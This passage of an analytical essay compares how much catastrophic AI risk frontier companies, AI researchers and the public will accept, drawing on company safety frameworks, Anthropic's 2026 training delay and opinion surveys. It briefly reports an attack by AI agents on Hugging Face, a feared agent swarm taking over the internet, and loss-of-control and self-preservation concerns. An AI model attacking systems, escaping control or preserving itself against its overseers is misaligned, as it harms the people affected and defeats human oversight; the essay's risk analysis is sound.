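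OpenAI's standard for releasing a dangerous model is that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised stronger requirements to back up that phrase. A critic on an online forum, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the result "super vague" and could not tell what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" without specifying how likely a harm must be to count as material.

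The gap is widest for loss of control over AI, the danger behind many of the extinction warnings. xAI did not specify how much of this risk it would tolerate. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind linked its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. It called its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

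In the May 2025 version of its safety policy, which SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", but it gave no figure for an acceptable level. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". For its own models, it promises to explain whether the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". An acceptance threshold summarises this comparison, but the policy doesn't state how much benefit would justify a given risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the benefits justify the risks. If their case depends heavily on the risk that other companies pose anyway, the board and a trust that helps choose the board must also approve it.

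The company's findings use similar language. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the part of the report on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, though it thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's agreement is useful evidence because it had seen confidential data. But the public still can't tell whether "low" means one in a thousand or one in a million, a difference that matters enormously for a harm as large as extinction.

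### The argument from rivals

Under the first versions of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that a careful company shouldn't stop alone. The 2025 version already contained similar reasoning. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival built something as dangerous without them, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

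OpenAI has a similar clause in the framework it revised in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger in the world had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition limits added risk, but OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningfully" either.

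A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposed that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if one of its competitors does. On these assumptions, it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone, because the risk of things going badly would rise from 20% to 40%.

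This assumes that Anthropic will get there first if it stays in the race. Suppose that it is one of four equally placed companies and has only a one-in-four chance. The total risk if it stays is a quarter of 20% plus three-quarters of 40%, or 35%. Staying still helps, but by 5 points instead of 20. Now suppose that a fourth competitor makes everyone hurry, so that each company's system becomes 6 points more dangerous. The total rises to 41%, and Anthropic would do better to leave. In general:

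added risk = (extra danger from a faster race) − (chance the company gets there first × how much safer its system would be)

So the argument holds only if several things are true. Somebody else must be willing and able to build the technology. The company making the argument must be more careful than whoever would replace it, and have a good enough chance of leading for that care to matter. Its participation must not speed up the others too much. And stopping alone must be the only alternative to carrying on, since a joint slowdown might be better than both.

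There is good evidence that other companies would continue developing AI if one paused, at least for now. It is much harder to show that any one company is the safest. Several may sincerely believe they are, but at most one can be right. Anthropic also wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

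The formula also leaves out a company's influence on its rivals' safety, which Amodei considers central. He believes that Anthropic lowers the overall risk by starting a "race to the top". When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races and drawing others into both, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks the best safety practice on offer is still "woefully inadequate". Whether Anthropic raises or lowers the overall risk depends on which effect is larger, and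 neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz measures them.

Lifland is very cautious, but he accepts a version of the argument. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. But if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, as slowly as he could without losing. He considers the technology extremely dangerous, but he would build it in that case because he would expect the alternative to be worse.

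A reckless person can make the same argument, because it doesn't depend on how much risk the speaker would accept. An executive who would accept a 30% added risk of catastrophe for a place in history can truthfully say that other companies are building AI too, and has a strong incentive to judge them careless.

A company with a long lead can't justify taking risks by saying that someone else is about to build the same thing, so its conduct would show how much risk it accepts without pressure from rivals. Anthropic has promised that if it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk "is contained". On paper, that is a much lower tolerance for risk than its executives' p(doom) figures suggest.

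The promise may never take effect, though. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had reached its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, a judgement "based on what we expect from future models". That largely satisfies the first half of the condition. But Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no other company was close. Outside the cases it lists, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

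### The decisions to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He had dismissed the pause that others proposed in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly building its own successors, and because the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

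He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these, which lets outsiders check a slowdown but doesn't slow anything down. Yet Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A company that believes this and keeps going is passing up a large reduction in risk, unless it thinks slowing down alone wouldn't achieve it. The September essay therefore shows that Amodei would prefer a lower total risk and would accept limits on his own company if rivals had them too, but not how much added risk he would take. We would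 expect the same position from A, the hypothetical employee who builds because stopping alone looks more dangerous.

Within days the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. This is weak evidence of caution, because endorsing a collective slowdown doesn't constrain a company until someone enforces it, and a leader willing to accept catastrophic risk could endorse one and expect nothing to come of it. The endorsements do make it harder to argue that coordination is hopeless, at least among American companies. If each of them says it would slow down along with the others, they still lack a way to bind themselves. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

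Anthropic went further on its own in November. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did this mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which can be stolen). As an experiment, it also adopted a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident caused the delay, that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, and that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic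 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

These decisions to hold back can put an upper limit on tolerance for risk. Anthropic's leaders chose to wait six weeks rather than accept the extra risk of starting in November with the security and alignment they had. How cautious that was depends on how much extra risk they thought they were avoiding, and Amodei gave no estimate. Refusing an extra tenth of a percentage point of catastrophic risk would be very careful, but nearly anyone would refuse an extra 5 points. Part of the delay is also weak evidence about attitudes to catastrophe, because even a company with no fear of extinction would want to stop competitors and foreign spies from stealing its most valuable product.

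Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay gives everyone else a median of only two to three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues think their model slightly underestimates it.

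They consider the 14-day wait more important. They project that if Anthropic kept to it as AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. They expect that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these delays are medians of wide distributions.

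| Measure | Who would be bound | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | All frontier companies, by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The two-to-three-day figure shows that Anthropic's pretraining delay slowed the industry very little, so the decision doesn't amount to a refusal to take part in a dangerous race. That doesn't make the delay a sham. Amodei's stated purpose was a safer and better-guarded model, and six weeks of work might achieve that even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. His willingness to accept a much longer wait if it applies to everybody fits the argument from rivals and a commercial motive equally well.

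Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying either. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that after such a public announcement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

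Amodei's clearest statement about stopping altogether is also in the November essay. He considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a promise to stop only if Anthropic came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Anthropic could therefore continue at a 25% or even 60% risk of disaster, because safety would still be possible. He may well have meant something stricter. Anthropic could clarify the promise in a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which it plans to publish by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Pretraining is due to begin the same month.

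## Where AI researchers and the public differ in surveys

Frontier companies seldom disclose how much risk they would accept, so this section uses surveys, in which hundreds or thousands of people answer the same question. Most surveys have measured how dangerous people think AI is, so they are better evidence of risk estimates than of risk tolerance.

### Estimates of the danger

The best-known figures come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Many respondents received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

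| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are two or three times the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. So Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is less unusual among AI researchers than it may sound, although that estimate covers only the next ten years.

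The last row is a reason not to treat these numbers as precise. The median for extinction caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general, even though the first risk is part of the second and so can't be more likely.

The survey is also three years old. Its respondents collectively gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the proof made with Claude came after three years. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon, but they were still unpublished in March 2026.

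*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. It also argues that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and points out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a broader complaint, that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

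Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, which weakens the survey as evidence of how dangerous AI is. This matters less for comparing attitudes, because people decide whether to build AI based on what they believe, whether or not they are right. It would be a bigger problem for the comparison if many respondents had no settled estimate and made one up for the survey, because that number wouldn't have guided their decisions.

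The public tends to give higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers do. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed Americans in 2023 and found that their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% of respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but that answer can't be converted into a probability.

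Those polls used different questions from the AI Impacts survey, so a study that gave both groups the same questions is more useful. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 experts and 396 registered US voters. Respondents estimated how likely each of 18 possible harms was in the next decade or two and how badly it would affect society. Voters rated existential risks, including extinction and the collapse of civilisation, as more likely than the experts did. They also rated the 18 harms overall as more likely and more damaging. Both groups ranked the harms similarly, rating existential risks as less likely than most others but more harmful.

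Gruetzemacher and colleagues can't tell whether the experts were complacent about technology they help create or the voters were too alarmed. The 118 experts may also be unusual, since the researchers emailed 8,000 people to recruit them. But if experts in general see less danger, many of them resemble B, the hypothetical employee who builds AI because the risk seems tiny.

### Why percentages for rare events are unreliable

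The difference in estimates may be smaller than it looks, or may not exist, because answers about unlikely events depend heavily on the form of the question. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, a shift that would turn 15% into something like one in several million. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events.

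The answer scale is part of the problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a slider with one-percentage-point steps, so a voter who thought extinction had a one-in-10,000 chance had to choose between 0% and 1%. Mistakes also tend to raise the average, because nobody can answer below zero. Suppose 90 people out of 100 think the chance is 0.1%, and the other ten have no idea and choose 50%. The mean is then about 5%, fifty times what nearly everyone believes. The median is better to report because it would still be 0.1%, but it doesn't help when most people are guessing.

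AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less prone to this. Those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. So reflection doesn't seem to lower the estimates, although people who are already worried probably think about the subject more.

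In a newer survey, experts rather than the public gave the higher probability, at least for a smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey, from May and June 2026, in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the public at 35%, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, at 70%.

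Both this result and the earlier ones may arise because people without a firm view choose answers near the middle of the scale, which makes their estimates too high for very unlikely events and too low for likely ones. The public's 35% for an event that kills 50 people is only about twice the 15% that Rethink Priorities found for the death of everyone, whereas the experts' 62% is about twelve times the AI Impacts median of 5%. These ratios are rough because the figures come from different samples and cover different periods, but the public's two numbers look too close together.

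The institute also asked experts about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. The median estimate rises to 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. An expert and a voter could therefore agree about how dangerous such a system would be but give very different estimates because they disagree about how soon anyone will build it.

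### Similar worries, different hopes

Surveys that don't ask for probabilities avoid some of these problems. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories. As mentioned earlier, only 3% named existential risk.

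Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were all more common. The 3% depends on how the team defined its categories, because it counted worries about "alignment and control" (4%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Even together, the three categories come to about 8% at most.

The team compared the researchers' answers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The two groups differed much more about the benefits.

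| View of AI | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, so small differences between the two groups would mean little. But these gaps are large, and the researchers who worked in Britain did not differ substantially from the rest.

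O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a study by Luye Bao and colleagues, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public.

The most important difference between the groups may be in the benefits they expect. Like the Spanish oncologists, AI researchers may accept more risk because they value the benefits more. The 36% of the British public who see no positive impact have no reason to accept any risk.

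Some researchers may also see little danger because they haven't come across the arguments for it. Of the 111 experts Field surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

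Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research, but worrying about AI could also lead people to learn the field's vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the passage should have had more effect, though a text that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test.

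### Support for building

Surveys about whether to build AI measure risk tolerance more directly than surveys about how dangerous AI is, though the answers also reflect people's risk estimates and the benefits they expect.

One question in the AI Impacts survey comes closer than most to measuring how much catastrophic risk AI researchers accept. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were told to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so they could not justify faster progress as a way to keep a less careful rival from taking the lead. Even so, 38% chose faster progress, 35% chose slower progress and 27% chose the current speed.

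More than a third of AI researchers wanted AI to advance faster even when everyone could have slowed down together. They may have been the ones who saw little danger, or they may have thought that delay was dangerous or that curing diseases sooner was worth some risk.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters were clearly more likely than experts to want AI development slowed, while experts were more likely to want it maintained or accelerated. But voters also thought the harms were more likely and more severe, so they could have exactly the same tolerance for risk as the experts. Voters weren't more hostile to technology companies either, since about 26% would leave most of the management of AI risks to them, compared with about 15% of experts.

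Believing that AGI is inevitable also seems to matter. In the University College London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that it is, and they were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among them, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. A, the employee who builds because others will, would combine the same beliefs. However, these are group results, and the researchers who were worried may not be the ones who wanted faster development.

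O'Donovan and colleagues summarise another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In that survey, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit. The majority's choice doesn't necessarily show caution, because respondents decided for themselves what was acceptable. Many in the majority may also have felt they were giving up little, since 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

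#### The same questions about AI with subjective experience

The best comparison of researchers' and the public's support for building AI is about an unusual kind of system, one that could perceive and feel, so that there would be "something it is like" to be it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024.

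The two groups had similar expectations about when such a system would exist. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of existing, and the median was 2050 in both groups. Others estimated the chance that it would exist by a given year. The researchers' median was 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, while the public's was 30% and 60%. The public was more inclined to think it would never exist.

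Researchers and the public disagreed much more about whether anyone should build such systems. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), researchers averaged −0.70 and the public averaged 0.20 on the statement that developers should never build them.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers who agree | Public who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | 17% | 41% |
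| Developers should actively try to build it | 41% | 27% |
| Governments should ban it | 15% | 31% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should adopt safeguards now | 68% | 85% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

The researchers and the public made similar forecasts about whether such systems would exist, but disagreed about whether to allow them. This does not necessarily mean that the researchers tolerate more risk. The public also thought the systems more dangerous than the researchers did (last row of the table), so a difference in risk estimates could explain part of the disagreement.

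Differences in perceived danger may not explain all of the disagreement about building. Researchers and the public differ by 13 points on danger and 24 on never building, although gaps in agreement with two different statements aren't directly comparable. A better test would compare researchers and members of the public who gave the same answer about danger, to see whether they still differed about building. If they did, differences in perceived danger could not easily account for the gap, and the remaining explanations would be tolerance for risk, expected benefits and moral objections. Each respondent rated a random seven of the 14 statements, so roughly a quarter of them should have rated both.

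Moral objections could be important here, since a person might oppose creating a machine that can suffer because they care about the machine, without fearing for humanity. Dreksler and colleagues could not separate concern for people from concern for the AI. Someone who opposes a sentient chatbot for the AI's sake might not worry much about an AI that designs medicines, so the results may not apply to frontier AI in general.

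The public was also divided over building such systems, with 31% disagreeing that developers should never do it. Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the US public, which O'Donovan and colleagues also describe, found that the experts were more optimistic about AI but that both groups wanted more regulation. Polls of the public alone give more detail on its views about acceptable risk and the pace of development.

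### What this says about frontier company staff

These surveys group the staff of frontier companies with everyone else in industry or AI research. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying frontier developers specifically, because their own sample was more general.

The closest available comparison is between researchers in industry and academia. Grace and colleagues found that both groups gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. The share who named existential risk as their main worry, 3%, was also similar across the two groups, according to Responsible AI UK. So working for a company does not in itself seem to change how likely people think a catastrophe is. But "industry" includes people who build fraud detectors for banks as well as people who train the largest models. O'Donovan and colleagues did find one difference, which is that industry researchers were more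 likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

Field's survey suggests that an average for a frontier company could be misleading, because such companies employ both AI safety researchers and industry researchers, whose views differed widely. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry researchers 3.57. Both groups were very small, though. The industry group had fewer than 20 people, and most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship programme, which also supported the study.

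The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent but doesn't represent AI companies any better. In an earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), of its 277 experts, only 57 were industry professionals and more than half were economists or staff at policy think tanks. Surveys that find people through their publications may miss employees who publish little because they work on secret models. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as AI research moves into companies that prefer secrecy.

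Frontier staff also choose where they work. Someone who thinks AI is hopelessly dangerous may refuse to join Anthropic, which would lower the average risk estimate among staff, while someone who thinks it is dangerous but fixable may join for that reason, which would raise it. The staff average could therefore be higher or lower than the wider field's 5%. Frontier staff have devoted their careers to building the most capable AI, so they probably expect at least as much benefit from it as other AI researchers do, which would raise their acceptance threshold.

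A company could learn more without a large study by asking its staff the AI Impacts question about pace, along with each person's estimate of the risk. Employees who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still wanted everyone to go faster could not say that a rival had forced them to build. If most of those with high estimates wanted everyone to slow down, that would support the view that they build because others do.

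## How much risk the public says it would accept

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked 933 Australians to weigh a chance of catastrophe from AI against solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

This question measures risk tolerance almost directly, because it stated both the probability and the benefit. About half of the respondents would not accept a 1% risk for those benefits. The others would accept 1% or weren't sure, and one question can't show how much more risk they would accept. If few were unsure, the highest risk the median respondent would accept is somewhere near 1%.

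Aaronson would accept a 2% risk, though for a different benefit, which would put him in the more tolerant half of these Australians but not obviously among the most tolerant. C, the hypothetical employee who would accept 25%, probably would be among the most tolerant. The strictness of a 1% limit also depends on what counts as "catastrophic", which Noetel's article doesn't specify. A 1% limit on the chance of extinction is much less strict than a 1% limit on the chance of an attack that kills a thousand people.

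In SARA, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay, although most respondents over 40 would probably not live to see the technology's benefits in that case.

But a person who expects no benefit from AI loses nothing by waiting. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, found that 64% of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024. Many supporters of a delay may therefore not be giving up anything they wanted. The question about climate change and longer lives is less affected by this problem, because respondents had to suppose that the benefits were real.

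### The comparison with aviation

SARA's best-known result is that 94% of respondents expect AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide. He writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. He doesn't show in the article how he calculated these figures, but they can be approximately reconstructed.

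Noetel compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 330 people on each plane, that is roughly 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times 150. He also cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. These match the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance of a catastrophe, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. The AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe, including a 3% chance of extinction.

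Suppose that extinction kills all 8.2 billion people, that a lesser catastrophe kills a tenth of them, and that the risk is spread evenly over 75 years:

| Forecasters | Extinction | Lesser catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation's 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1.75% | About 607,000 | About 4,000 |
| AI experts | 3% | 9% | About 4.3 million | About 28,000 |

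This reproduces the first multiple and comes close to the second, so Noetel may have done something similar. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer for the experts. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was a 5% chance of extinction. Spread over 100 years, that is about 4.1 million expected deaths a year, or 27,000 times as many as aviation causes.

The arithmetic is reasonable, but it compares an actual death toll with an average over many possible futures. About 150 people die in a typical year of flying. In most of the futures behind the AI figure, AI kills few people or none, and in a few it kills nearly everyone. The AI figure also rests on forecasts of a kind that can shift by orders of magnitude with the wording of a question. But even if the superforecasters' estimates were a hundred times too high, AI would still be about 40 times as deadly as flying.

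For people who fly, the multiple is smaller than 4,000. Someone who takes two flights a year has about a one-in-15-million annual chance of dying in a crash, while the superforecasters' estimates imply that everybody has about a one-in-14,000 annual chance of dying from AI. For that traveller, AI is about 1,100 times riskier than flying.

It's harder to believe that 94% of Australians would accept no more risk from AI than aviation's record implies. For AI to cause no more than 150 expected deaths a year, its chance of causing extinction over a century would have to be below one in 550,000. Respondents may have taken "AI systems" to mean products like chatbots or tools that read X-rays, and it would be ordinary to want those to be as safe as an airliner.

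The survey's results suggest that people didn't mean the aviation standard literally. Half of the sample refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, but if everyone answered both questions, at least 44% wanted aviation-level safety without refusing the 1% risk. Even if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, a 1% risk spread over 75 years would be about 700 times as deadly as commercial flying. The 1% question is therefore the better guide to how much risk people would accept, because only that question included a benefit in exchange for the risk.

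### American polls on slowing down

American pollsters have mostly asked about the pace of development, and some have mentioned the possible downsides of caution. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

Slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI soon, and most Americans don't seem to. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The 64% would see the slowdown in Quinnipiac's question as a benefit.

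Falling behind another country is a more serious drawback of caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach that manages the risks and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This question is better than one about safety alone, but respondents who chose care did not have to accept that China would win. They could reasonably hope to be careful and still stay ahead.

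AP-NORC's question about the government's priorities has the same weakness, because respondents could call every goal important and so didn't have to say which they would give up first. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth as highly important, and about half said the same of innovation.

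When a poll includes slowing down as an option, only a minority of Americans choose to stop AI development. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News article on a poll from the same month, also reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

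In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Only 30% chose to stop, so at least 43% were concerned but did not choose that option. They may think the danger is remote, or that a slower pace would make it small enough. The people who run AI companies are therefore not alone in worrying about extinction while wanting the work to continue.

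Amodei and other leaders of those companies have also called for a slower pace, so wanting AI to slow down doesn't set the public apart from them. The public differs more from AI researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of researchers preferred faster progress, while only 8% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too slowly. The questions were worded differently and asked three eventful years apart, so part of that difference may come from wording and timing.

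#### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The most detailed American survey on building very capable AI is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which polled 2,000 US adults. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that has a strong position on the subject and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level" AI, which matches skilled professionals, and "Superhuman" AI, which significantly exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. They then rated lists of benefits and risks for each.

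| How AI should be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or only once people can confirm it is controllable and safe | 56% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% includes 30% who would never allow superhuman AI. They may be unwilling to accept any risk, or they may dislike the technology for reasons unrelated to danger. The other 34% want confirmation that it is safe first. We can't tell whether they would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster or want a guarantee of safety, which no engineer could give.

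The sponsor's interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the questionnaire gave benefits as much space as risks. But it described superhuman AI in somewhat alarming terms, telling respondents that many AI researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman systems to happen rapidly, potentially within months or even weeks. Respondents could also support conflicting policies. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least a third must have supported both.

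Respondents' ratings of individual risks barely distinguish extinction from smaller harms. Of those surveyed, 66% considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% thought the same about power becoming concentrated in whoever creates it. The question measures whether people recognise something as a reason, not how much weight they give it, so it is of little use for working out how much risk they would accept.

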